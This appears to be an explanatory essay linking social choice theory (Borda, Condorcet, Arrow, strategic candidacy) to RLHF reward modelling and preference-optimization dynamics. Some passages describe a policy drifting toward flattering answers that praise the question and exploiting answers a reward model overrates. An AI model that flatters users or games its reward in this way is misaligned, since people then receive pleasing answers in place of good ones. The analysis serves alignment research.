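# Aggregating preferences when the optimizer itself generates the candidates

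## Voting on a fixed list, and training on answers the model writes

Social choice theory is the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. It grew out of an eighteenth-century argument between two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, about how to run elections. Theorists usually start with a set of voters and a list of candidates that somebody else has drawn up, then ask which rule should pick the winner. A candidate (economists often write "alternative") can be anything open to choice, such as a person, a tax policy, a paragraph of text, or an AI model. The slate is the set of candidates put to the vote, as opposed to all that could exist.

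AI companies now aggregate preferences too. To make a chatbot more helpful, they show people two of its answers to the same question, record which one people prefer, and train the chatbot to produce more answers like it. The chatbot being trained therefore supplies the candidates people vote on, so older work on how nominations, duplicates and agendas sway elections is relevant to how such models turn out.

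### Majorities, cycles and six voting rules

A ranking orders the candidates from best to worst, so a voter who puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates as follows.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

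Many rules use these ballots to compare candidates two at a time. If p(x≻y) is the share of voters who prefer x to y, the majority margin is M(x,y) = p(x≻y) − p(y≻x), which is positive when x wins the head-to-head vote. Eleven of the 21 voters rank C above B, so C's margin over B is 1/21, the smallest possible winning margin with 21 voters. C also beats A by 13 votes to 8 and D by 14 to 7. This makes C a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head.

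Some electorates have no candidate who beats every other in a majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with Condorcet's discovery of this problem in 1785. It can arise with only three voters. Suppose one ranks the candidates A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

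An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking, score or lottery. The table describes six rules and applies each to the 21 voters. Its definitions of instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze follow *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025).

| Rule | How it works | Winner | Loser whose withdrawal changes the winner |
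|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places wins. | A | C (B would win) |
| Borda | Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate it ranks lower. The highest total wins. | B | D (C would win) |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, pass those ballots to their next choice, and repeat until one candidate remains. | B | A (C would win) |
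| Copeland | The candidate that wins the most head-to-head majority votes wins. | C | none |
| Ranked Pairs | Go through the head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest, keeping each unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. The candidate with no kept defeat wins. | C | none |
| Schulze | A chain of victories is as strong as its smallest margin. A candidate wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. | C | none |

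A candidate's Borda points also equal the total number of votes it collects across its head-to-head contests. B's 44 points, for example, are 13 votes against A, 10 against C and 21 against D. Dividing by 63 (21 voters times three opponents) gives 0.70, B's average share of the vote against the other candidates. From here on, "Borda score" means this average, which depends on who the opponents are.

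### Spoilers

A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins. The last column of the table lists spoilers, and D is the strangest of them because all 21 voters rank B above it. With D on the slate, Borda elects B by 44 points to C's 38. Without D, it elects C by 24 to 23. The difference arises because D's presence adds 21 points to B's score but only 14 to C's. Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Schulze have no spoilers here because C is a Condorcet winner and still beats every remaining candidate when any loser is removed.

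Real elections seldom give such clean evidence. Berker and colleagues use the example of the race for governor of Oregon on November 6, 1934. Charles Martin, the Democrat, won with 116,677 votes, 39 percent of the three-way total. Peter Zimmerman, a Republican running as an independent, took 95,519, and Joe Dunne, the official Republican nominee, took 86,923. Together the two Republicans had 182,442 votes, about 61 percent.

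It looks like a textbook split vote, but whether either Republican was a spoiler depends on voters' second choices, which plurality ballots do not record. Assuming everyone still voted for one of the remaining two candidates, Dunne would have needed about 66 percent of Zimmerman's voters to beat Martin if Zimmerman had not run, and Zimmerman would have needed about 62 percent of Dunne's if Dunne had not run. Those shares would have been easy to reach if party loyalty decided everything, but Zimmerman was an unusual Republican. Herzig (1963), in *The Oregon Commonwealth Federation*, describes a progressive who held office in the State Grange, the state's largest farm organization, and campaigned for public electric power. The State Federation of Labor endorsed him, and most rank-and-file union members in Oregon were Democrats. Martin was a former Republican campaigning as a supporter of Roosevelt's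 New Deal, so a fair number of Zimmerman's voters might well have gone to him. It is plausible that the split elected Martin, but the vote counts alone cannot settle it.

### Arrow's condition

The American economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a good voting rule ought to meet and asked which rules met them, rather than examining rules one by one. The condition closest to the spoiler problem is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ordering of any two candidates to depend only on how individual voters order those two.

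Borda fails it, as the 21 voters show. If the seven voters who rank B, D, C, A move D below C, B keeps its 44 points but C rises from 38 to 45. C therefore overtakes B in the group's ranking, even though no voter has changed their view of B against C.

Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for producing a group ranking satisfies both this condition and four others that sound mild. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings. It must always return a ranking, which may have ties but no cycles. It must put x above y whenever every voter does. And it must not have a dictator, meaning a single voter whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

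The three-voter cycle illustrates why. Suppose a rule has to name one winner in that cycle and names A. If B is removed, C beats A by two votes to one. A rule that follows the majority when only two candidates are left would then name C, which makes B a spoiler. The same problem arises if the rule first names B or C. The theorem shows that no rule of this kind can exclude all such cases, but it doesn't establish how often they arise.

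Strictly, Arrow's condition concerns people changing their opinions about a fixed slate, whereas a spoiler changes the slate. His problem takes the alternatives and the people as already fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a recurring election with new candidates each time falls outside this framework, but the theorem is still relevant because if no rule is good enough for one fixed slate, presumably none is good enough for a series of changing ones. Berker and colleagues note that most later research has also treated the set of candidates as fixed.

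### Training a model on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on preferences that nobody can write down as a full set of instructions. It relies on people being far better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at spelling it out, a point Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make at the start of their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

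The model being trained is called the policy, π, and it assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers. Training starts from π₀, which has already learned to predict text and then to imitate sample answers. To keep the formulas short, we fix a single prompt and write x and y for answers to it.

First, the developers sample answers from the policy, usually two for each prompt. These are the slate.

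Next, the developers collect comparisons. An annotator reads two answers and marks the better one. If the annotator ranks several answers at once, the developers typically break the ranking into pairs.

The comparisons then go into fitting a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a score. The link between scores and votes is usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that x beats y is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

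p(x≻y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that x wins 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points 88 percent. Fitting means choosing r to minimize the loss

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l))))

where the sum runs over all comparisons, w is the answer the annotator preferred and l is the other one. A comparison in which r puts the preferred answer two points ahead adds 0.13 to the loss. One in which r has the two answers the wrong way round by the same distance adds 2.13. The fit therefore goes mostly into repairing confident mistakes.

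Finally, training adjusts the policy to maximize

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The second is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting distribution. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they part. The weight τ sets the price of moving; Halpern and colleagues write it as 1/β. If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy would be

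π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

so each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. With a small τ, a slight difference in reward becomes a large difference in how often the model gives an answer.

The developers can then sample again from the new policy, collect fresh comparisons and repeat the whole procedure.

In social choice terms, the reward model aggregates annotators' preferences. Annotators disagree, sometimes because one of them made a mistake and sometimes because they want different things, and fitting the model reduces both kinds of disagreement to one score per answer. Under ideal conditions, these scores rank the answers in the same order as Borda scores. A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle. If Condorcet's three voters compare each pair of A, B and C, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same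 score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each vote went two to one.

### Where the loop closes

In the first round, the list of candidates is still fixed from outside the process, as in an ordinary election. π₀ wrote the answers before annotators compared any, so the comparisons could not have influenced which answers people saw.

The resemblance to voting on a fixed list ends when developers sample again, because the answers on the second ballot come from a policy that training has already shifted toward whatever won on the first. In a made-up example, a tenth of the starting policy's answers open by praising the question, and annotators slightly prefer them, choosing them 60 percent of the time over otherwise equal answers. That is a reward gap of about 0.4. With τ at 0.2, training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of praise by about 7.4, which raises its share from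 10 to 45 percent. If the developers sample again, measure the KL penalty from the new policy and find the same gap, the share rises to about 86 percent after the second round. By then most pairs consist of two answers that both praise the question, so annotators rarely get to choose between praise and its absence.

Part of the loop remains even when developers collect all their comparisons once and never return to the annotators. During the last step, the policy keeps generating new candidate answers, and a fitted reward model scores them in place of people.

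### Five kinds of influence

The generator is whoever or whatever produces the slate. It may be a political party, a committee chair who sets the agenda, a company that enters models on a public leaderboard, or a policy in training. A generator can affect the outcome in at least five ways, and protecting against one often does not protect against the others.

1. Which candidates stand. D decided the Borda election above without any hope of winning it. In training, an answer that the policy never samples gets no votes, and the weak answers it does sample serve as opponents that make other answers look good.

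2. How many copies stand. Duplicating a politician is hard. Duplicating a text is trivial, and Berker and colleagues point out that a developer can just as easily enter a second version of an AI model with slightly different fine-tuning. Language models do it constantly. One substantive answer comes out, as Halpern and colleagues describe, in paraphrases, in a different order, or at greater length.

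3. How often the generator tries. When only a sample of people vote, luck enters. An answer that exactly half the population prefers to its rival has about a 5 percent chance of winning at least eight of ten votes. Submit twenty such answers, each to its own ten voters, and the chance that at least one of them does so well is about 68 percent.

4. What new options it invents. Annotators may be split between a short answer and a thorough one until the model writes a short answer with the details underneath, and a majority prefers that to both. Nothing here is a copy or a lucky draw, and people may be truly better off. The outcome still depends on which new option someone thought of, and on whose behalf.

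5. How it exploits errors in the estimate. Comparisons cover a tiny part of an effectively unlimited space of answers, and for all the rest the reward model extrapolates. Some of those scores are too high. A policy that searches for high scores will tend to find them. With repeated tries in a noisy vote, people at least judge every entry; an answer that profits from a faulty reward model may win without anyone having read it.

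A trained policy need not be a schemer, even though words like "exploit" and "try" suggest one. Training raises the probability of a high-scoring answer just as fast when the reward model is wrong about the answer as when the answer is good. The formula for π* includes a starting probability and a reward, but no term for motive. Similarly, Zimmerman's candidacy would have had the same effect on Dunne even if Zimmerman had wanted nothing except to be governor of Oregon.

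But selection produces some of the five effects more readily than others. It rewards each answer for its own score, so it makes high-scoring answers and their paraphrases more common, along with answers that the reward model overrates. A decoy like D has a low score, so the last step of training makes it rarer, even if its presence would help another answer in the next round of comparisons. Selection alone would favor decoys only if someone chose among whole policies by how they performed in later rounds, as a developer might by running several trainings side by side and keeping the most successful. Developers also usually choose the number of tries themselves.

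## The voting rule inside reward training, and why it depends on what is sampled

If a reward model can give every answer its own score and has seen enough comparisons, it ranks answers by their Borda scores. The opponents in those scores are whatever answers the developers sampled. Let q(x) be the probability that a sampled answer is x, and suppose the developers draw both answers in each pair independently from q. The Borda score of x against q is then

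S(x) = Σ q(y) · p(x≻y)

where the sum runs over every answer y, and x counts as beating itself half the time. In words, S(x) is the chance that a random annotator prefers x to a random opponent from q.

### From the loss function to Borda

With a very large number of comparisons, the average Bradley-Terry loss becomes

L(r) = Σ q(x) · q(y) · p(x≻y) · log(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

summed over all ordered pairs of answers. To find the best score for x, consider what happens to the loss when r(x) rises a little. Write σ for the logistic function, so that σ(r(x) − r(y)) is the model's predicted chance that x beats y. The loss changes at the rate

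∂L/∂r(x) = q(x) · Σ q(y) · [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x≻y)]

Each bracket is a predicted win rate minus an actual one. If x wins more often than the model predicts, the sum is negative and a higher r(x) lowers the loss. If x wins less often than predicted, a lower r(x) does. The fit settles only when the two sides balance for every answer:

Σ q(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = S(x)

The fitted model may therefore be wrong about particular match-ups, but it gets each answer's average win rate right. The left-hand side depends on x only through r(x), and it rises with r(x) because every term in it does. So r(x) is larger than r(z) exactly when S(x) is larger than S(z), which means the scores rank the answers in Borda order.

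Halpern and colleagues trace the balance equation to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate tournament players, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated its link to Borda in nearly the form above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought this link to RLHF, where the disagreements that the fit averages out are often between people.

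The proof relies on ideal conditions. Real comparisons cover few of the possible pairs, and a real reward model is a neural network, in which changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe restricted models that score one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The proof also needs the best-fitting scores to be finite. If an answer won every comparison, the loss would keep falling as its score grew without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that each answer's actual win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus a fixed multiple of its score. Under uniform sampling, the penalty therefore leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The answers in each pair must also be drawn independently. If developers pair answers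 in a correlated way, different answers face different mixes of opponents, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, find that the loss in average utility can then be unbounded.

Developers get a different voting rule if they first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the result, as many prominent projects do, according to Halpern and colleagues. This replaces p(x≻y) with 1 when it is above a half and with 0 when it is below. By the same proof, training then ranks answers by the share of sampled opponents they beat in a majority vote, which is the Copeland rule with opponents weighted by q. A Condorcet winner now comes first whatever the developers sample, but a 51–49 split counts the same as a 99–1 split. Developers also need several annotators for each pair, since a single vote is only a random draw from p, and averaging many such draws gives the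 Borda rule again.

### A slightly worse copy

Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 45 prefer B. B′ is a slightly worse version of B, perhaps the same text with a clumsy last sentence, and everyone ranks it immediately below B. The table shows the percentage of votes each answer gets against each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
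| A | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 100 |
| B′ | 45 | 0 | 50 |

B does 5 points worse than A against two of the opponents, A and B, and 45 points better than A against B′. Its lead in Borda score is therefore

S(B) − S(A) = 0.45 · q(B′) − 0.05 · (1 − q(B′)) = 0.5 · q(B′) − 0.05

which is positive exactly when B′ makes up more than a tenth of the samples. How the rest divides between A and B makes no difference. If the policy writes A 45 percent of the time, B 50 percent and B′ 5 percent, A leads by about 0.53 to 0.50. If it writes them 40, 40 and 20 percent of the time, B leads by 0.58 to 0.53. The same 100 people hold the same opinions in both cases, and A would beat either version of B in a majority vote.

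No set of Bradley-Terry scores could produce this table. On a single scale, A would have to score slightly above B and far above B′, so it would beat B′ almost every time. But A beats B′ only 55 percent of the time, because the 45 people who prefer B to A also prefer B′, a clumsy version of B, to A.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, identify a condition that rules out such reversals. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever x comes above y and y above z in the majority order, x beats z at least as often as x beats y, and at least as often as y beats z. Borda scores then give the same order for every q. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition, but the preferences in the table don't, because B beats B′ more often than A does. For any number of answers above two, they also construct preferences without strong transitivity that have a consistent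 majority order, yet the best answer can land in any position except last, depending on q. They prove that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, some q puts it first, but developers would already need to know people's preferences to choose that q.

The damage depends on how widely people agree that B′ is worse than B. If only 75 percent prefer B to B′, B′ must make up more than a fifth of the samples before B overtakes A. At 60 percent, B′ must make up more than half, and at 55 percent or below, B can never overtake A.

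This also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show from the Borda result. The 55 people who prefer A could help it by claiming to prefer B′ to B. B would then win only 45 percent of its comparisons with B′, and A would lead at every q.

### When annotators pick from a longer list

If people are truly indifferent between B and B′, pairwise training is safe in this example. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that indifference still causes trouble when annotators pick a favorite from three or more answers. The assumption that fails is the psychologist Duncan Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from Arrow's condition of the same name. Luce assumed that the ratio of the chances of choosing x and y stays the same whatever else is on the list.

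Xu and colleagues illustrate how Luce's assumption fails with guesses about a person's favorite pet. Half the population chooses "dog" over "cat". If "feline" is added to the list, the standard model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, predicts that each word will get a third of the choices. But cat lovers would split their half between the two synonyms, and "dog" would keep its half. Text routinely violates Luce's assumption because almost any answer has near-equivalents.

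A reward model that makes the assumption can give a higher score to the answer fewer people want. Suppose 60 percent of people want one kind of answer and 40 percent want another, and the list holds two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits its votes evenly, so each of its answers gets 30 percent and the minority's answer wins with 40 percent. The fitted model then scores the minority's answer 0.29 higher than either of the majority's. If the list held only one answer of each kind, the model would score the majority's answer 0.41 higher.

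For lists of three, the general formula in *RLHF and IIA* reduces to a threshold on the majority's share of the population. If the policy writes the majority's kind of answer with probability z, training favors the minority's kind whenever that share is below (1 + z)/3. When z is 0.9, for example, training favors the minority's kind even if the majority makes up 63 percent of the population.

Xu and colleagues found the effect in a real reward model too. They asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70 percent of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of tests when it was trained on pairs. When it was trained on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, it did so in less than 50 percent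 of tests and scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

The main results come from one prompt and simulated annotators, but the arithmetic behind them is general. If three informative answers split 70 percent of the vote evenly, each gets about 23 percent, less than the 30 percent that goes to a single short answer. Recording each vote as three pairwise wins for the favorite would not help, because every vote for the short answer would count as three wins over informative ones. Asking annotators for a full ranking and using all six pairs would help, because each informative answer would be compared with the short one separately and win 70 percent of the time.

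Some training methods have the problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration use no separate reward model and compare the probabilities that the policy gives to exact wordings. If the popular idea in the 60–40 population can be phrased in ten ways and the other idea in a hundred, inclusive learning should still produce the popular idea 60 percent of the time. It gives each popular phrasing 1.5 times the probability of each unpopular one, matching the 60–40 vote, but there are ten times as many unpopular phrasings, so the popular idea comes out only 13 percent of the time. Longer messages usually allow more phrasings, so Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favor long answers.

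### The case for Borda

B has a claim to win the election against A and B′ because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. Borda favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers with a narrow majority and many opponents. Halpern and colleagues trace this property through the literature, along with the usual complaint that Borda rewards blandness. For a chatbot that serves everyone with one policy, mild approval from nearly all users may well be better than a 55 percent majority.

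*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) defends Borda using these same rankings with different letters. Maskin argues that Arrow's condition forbids a rule from using evidence about how strongly people feel. The 45 people who rank B, B′, A put an option between B and A, which suggests a wide gap between the two. The 55 who rank A, B, B′ put nothing between A and B, so their preference may be weaker. Maskin therefore considers it reasonable that the 45 prevail under Borda.

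The inference assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the rankings, an observer has no reason to treat any of the three options differently. Any three utilities are then equally likely to belong to the options in any order. The gap between x and y is therefore larger on average when z lies between them, because it then covers the full distance from the highest utility to the lowest, and only part of that distance otherwise.

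Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. The group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person orders them and how many options each person puts between them. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with some undemanding requirements, such as treating all voters equally and all options equally. Plurality and instant runoff fail the weaker condition because they allow vote splitting. Nobody ranks B′ first, so it splits no first-place votes and is not a spoiler in Maskin's sense, even though its presence can change the winner.

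Maskin's proof uses a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, recover the result for finite electorates by also requiring that small changes in voters' preferences not have outsized effects. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also proves a version for finitely many voters. The conclusion is less secure with exactly three candidates, where Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that meet the weakened condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda.

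For reward training, exchangeability is the weak point. Anyone who reads the answers can see that B′ is a worse version of B, so even someone who barely prefers B to A will rank them B, B′, A. The position of B′ therefore doesn't show how strongly that person prefers B. If the policy had produced a slightly worse version of A instead, the same reasoning would lead us to conclude that the 55 who prefer A feel more strongly.

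Uneven sampling takes training further from Maskin's theorem, whose conditions treat all options alike. When an annotator ranks x above y, the vote adds to x's lead over y in proportion to the share of samples ranked between them plus half the combined share of x and y. If A, B and B′ make up 40, 40 and 20 percent of the samples, each of the 45 votes for B over A has a weight of 0.6, and each of the 55 votes for A over B has a weight of 0.4. The weights depend on how often the policy writes B′.

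Borda also does not reliably detect strong preferences when the slate contains little that would reveal them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, most of whose users come from high-income families. Most users say they would prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training then suppresses the information, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms students who need the money. If annotators compare only two answers, one with the Pell Grant information and one without it, Borda gives the same result as majority rule.

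### Where the opponents come from

Developers can choose the opponents in at least three ways. They can collect one set of comparisons and keep using it, so q stays fixed while the policy changes. They can sample new answers from the current policy in every round, so q changes with the policy. Or they can pick a fixed opponent and train the policy to beat it as often as possible.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, analyze training against a fixed opponent. Their objective is

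E[Ψ(p(y≻y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ turns probabilities into log-odds and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy is the same as in RLHF. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the policy's win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Azar and colleagues call this second version identity preference optimization, or IPO. Its optimum is

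π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(S(y)/τ)

with S(y) now the Borda score of y against μ.

IPO addresses a weakness of log-odds. If 80 percent of people prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer has about an even chance of winning all three of three comparisons. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that result gives an infinite gap between the scores, and no KL penalty, however large, could then stop an exact optimizer from giving the losing answer zero probability. IPO uses the win rate instead, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty still limits the optimizer. But IPO depends on the opponents as much as RLHF does. If more than a tenth of μ's answers are B′, IPO raises B's probability by a larger factor than A's.

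The difference between a fixed and a moving slate appears when training runs for several rounds. In this example, A, B and B′ start at 40, 40 and 20 percent, the IPO formula uses τ = 0.1, and each round's KL penalty is relative to the latest policy. The table compares reusing the first round's win rates with recalculating them from the current policy. B′ makes up the remainder in each case.

| Updates | Old comparisons: A | Old comparisons: B | New comparisons: A | New comparisons: B |
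|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 37% | 61% | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 48% | 52% |
| 3 | 18% | 82% | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 72% | 28% |

The first update moves the policy toward B and cuts B′ to about 2 percent, because B′ has the lowest score of the three. If training reuses the old comparisons, B's wins over B′ still count and B stays ahead. If it samples new comparisons, B′ rarely appears, so B gains little from beating it. A then scores higher from the second round on, and the policy moves back toward A. A developer who stopped after one round would therefore ship a model that mostly outputs B, even though three more rounds of the same procedure would produce one that mostly outputs A.

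Mixing old and new samples can preserve the distortion. If more than half of each round's answers still came from the starting policy, B′ would never fall below a tenth of the slate, and B would score higher than A in every round.

### Cycles and collapse over many rounds

Fresh sampling brought A back because there was a majority winner. In a Condorcet cycle there is none, and the policy can keep moving from one candidate to the next. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that writes mostly A gives C a high score, because C is compared mostly with A. As C becomes common, B's score rises, and as B becomes common, A's does.

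Chen and colleagues work out when such a loop settles down. They study repeated IPO in which a share λ of each slate comes from the current policy and the rest from an old one. The KL penalty is measured from a blend of the latest policy, with weight α, and the original. For a three-way cycle in which each winner gets a share ½ + a of the vote, the even mixture of all three answers is a resting point, but nearby policies oscillate instead of returning to it whenever

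α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

In Condorcet's three-voter cycle, a is 1/6. If all samples are fresh and the penalty always refers to the original policy, oscillation starts when τ falls below about 0.10. When α is 0.9, it starts when τ falls below 0.22, and when α is 1, no value of τ prevents it. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any preferences, the policy converges to a single mixture if α is below 1 and λ/τ is small enough.

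When preferences are strongly transitive, sampling doesn't change the order of the answers, but drawing fresh samples during training makes the policy increasingly favor the best one. For example, suppose one good answer beats another 60 percent of the time, and the two beat a poor answer 99 and 98.5 percent of the time, respectively. If the poor answer makes up 90 percent of the slate and the good ones share the rest equally, the good answers' win rates differ by only about 0.014, because most of their comparisons are with the poor answer and both almost always beat it. If the good answers make up 90 percent, the gap is about 0.09. With τ at 0.05, a gap of 0.014 raises the odds of the better answer relative to the other good one by a third, while a gap of 0.09 multiplies them by six. Training makes good answers more common, which widens the gap between their win rates in the next round.

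Chen and colleagues prove that if the KL penalty always uses the latest policy as its reference, the probability of the top answer approaches 1, however slim its lead. If the penalty is tied partly to the original policy, that probability stays below 1 but can still get very close. They find the same qualitative behavior in direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

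A test of the theory used small preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of 35,331 model answers that people had rated on several qualities. Each table covered four answers to one prompt, and each pair was compared on a randomly chosen quality. The IPO formula then ran for 3,000 rounds on each table. Among the 118 tables with cycles, oscillations grew on average as α or λ/τ increased. Among 4,924 strongly transitive tables, the same changes pushed the policy toward a single answer.

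These results were calculated from four-answer tables, without training a language model over those rounds. Only about 2 percent of the tables contained cycles, even though switching qualities from pair to pair makes cycles easier to produce. That suggests collapse is the more common danger. However, the experiments used only cyclic and strongly transitive tables, so they left out cases like A, B and B′, where majorities are consistent but the highest-scoring answer can still depend on which opponents are sampled.

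## Strategic candidacy: changing the result by standing or withdrawing

In training, an answer drops off the slate when the policy stops generating it, whereas political candidates decide for themselves whether to stand, so a spoiler can influence the result on purpose. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates as follows in a plurality election.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
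| 35 | B, C, A |
| 25 | C, B, A |

A wins with 40 first places to B's 35 and C's 25. If C withdraws, C's supporters vote for B, who beats A 60 to 40. So if C prefers B to A, C should withdraw. Likewise, if C started outside the race and preferred A to B, C could enter just to defeat B.

*Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (Cechlárová and Schlotter, 2026) mentions two strategic withdrawals from the 2017 French presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou stood aside to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round, and Macron did reach it. The Green candidate Yannick Jadot did the same for the Socialist Benoît Hamon, who was eliminated in the first round.

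### The model and the theorem

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, brought the decision to stand into voting theory. Their model has a finite list of potential candidates, and every voter and every candidate ranks all of them. The candidates first decide simultaneously whether to stand, and a voting rule then picks a winner from those who do. Candidates know who would win from each possible slate. As Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2013) point out in *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy*, they need not know how anyone will vote, or even how many voters there are.

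A rule is candidate stable if no candidate can gain by withdrawing when all the others stand, whatever the voters and candidates prefer. This means that everyone standing is always a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Plurality is not candidate stable because of cases like C's.

The theorem of Dutta and colleagues, in the version for candidates who do not vote, has the following premises.

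- There are at least three potential candidates and at least two voters.
- Voters may rank the candidates in any order, without ties. So may the candidates, except that each ranks themselves first.
- The rule names exactly one winner for every slate.
- The winner depends only on how the voters rank the candidates who stand.
- Unanimity holds: if every voter's favorite among those standing is the same candidate, that candidate wins.
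- The rule is candidate stable.

Only dictatorships satisfy all of these. There must be one voter whose favorite wins whenever all the potential candidates stand, or all but one. The theorem does not cover cases where fewer candidates stand.

If ties are broken by a fixed method, all six rules in the first section meet every premise except candidate stability, so each must fail candidate stability for some electorate, though not necessarily for every one. For example, with the 100 voters above, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland all elect B, and they still do if A or C withdraws.

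### From stability to a dictator

*Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) gives a short proof, which begins by showing that a candidate-stable rule has no spoilers when everyone stands. Suppose Z loses, but Z's withdrawal would change the winner from X to Y. The rule ignores Z's preferences, so the same would happen if Z preferred Y to X. Z would then gain by withdrawing, which candidate stability forbids.

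The next step strengthens unanimity by showing that a candidate can't win if every voter prefers one particular rival. Suppose Y wins when everyone stands, even though every voter prefers X to Y. If another candidate, Z, withdraws, Y still wins, because Z was not a spoiler. Voters' opinions of Z make no difference while Z is away, so every voter can move Z to the bottom of their ranking without changing the result. When Z returns, the winner must be Y or Z, since any other winner would also have won without Z, and Y won without Z. Repeating this for every candidate except X and Y leaves X at the top of every ballot, yet the winner is always Y or one of the candidates already moved to the bottom, which contradicts unanimity.

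These properties closely resemble Arrow's conditions, but his theorem doesn't apply directly. It requires a rule's choices to be consistent across slates of every size, down to pairs, so that they form a group ranking. Candidate stability only links the full slate to slates with one candidate missing. Ehlers and Weymark therefore use a version of Arrow's theorem by David Grether and Charles Plott, which requires consistency only on slates of at least a certain size. When that size is one less than the full slate, the theorem implies that the rule has a dictator.

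### Ways around the theorem

Letting candidates vote changes the theorem slightly. Each voting candidate ranks themselves first, so ordinary unanimity means little, and Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton use a version that ignores candidates' votes for themselves. Their 1998 draft describes a stable rule without a dictator, in which the voters are three candidates and one outsider. If only two candidates stand, the outsider picks the winner. If all three stand, the outsider chooses which two face each other first, and the candidates do the voting.

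When two of the candidates share a second choice, that candidate wins, even if the outsider likes them least. Neither of the two gains by leaving, since leaving could only change the winner from their second choice to their last. When the second choices form a cycle, the outsider can set the order so that the outsider's favorite wins, and that favorite would still win if a loser left. The exception is narrow because, as Ehlers and Weymark note, the impossibility returns if the rule must also satisfy a monotonicity condition that many common rules meet.

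Limiting the voters' preferences helps more. If there is always a Condorcet winner, electing that candidate is a stable rule. With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner always exists if the candidates can be lined up so that each voter likes them less and less going in either direction from their favorite. Limiting the candidates' preferences can also work. Berker and colleagues prove that rules unaffected by clones make standing safe if candidates always prefer a winner from a smaller set of clones that includes themselves.

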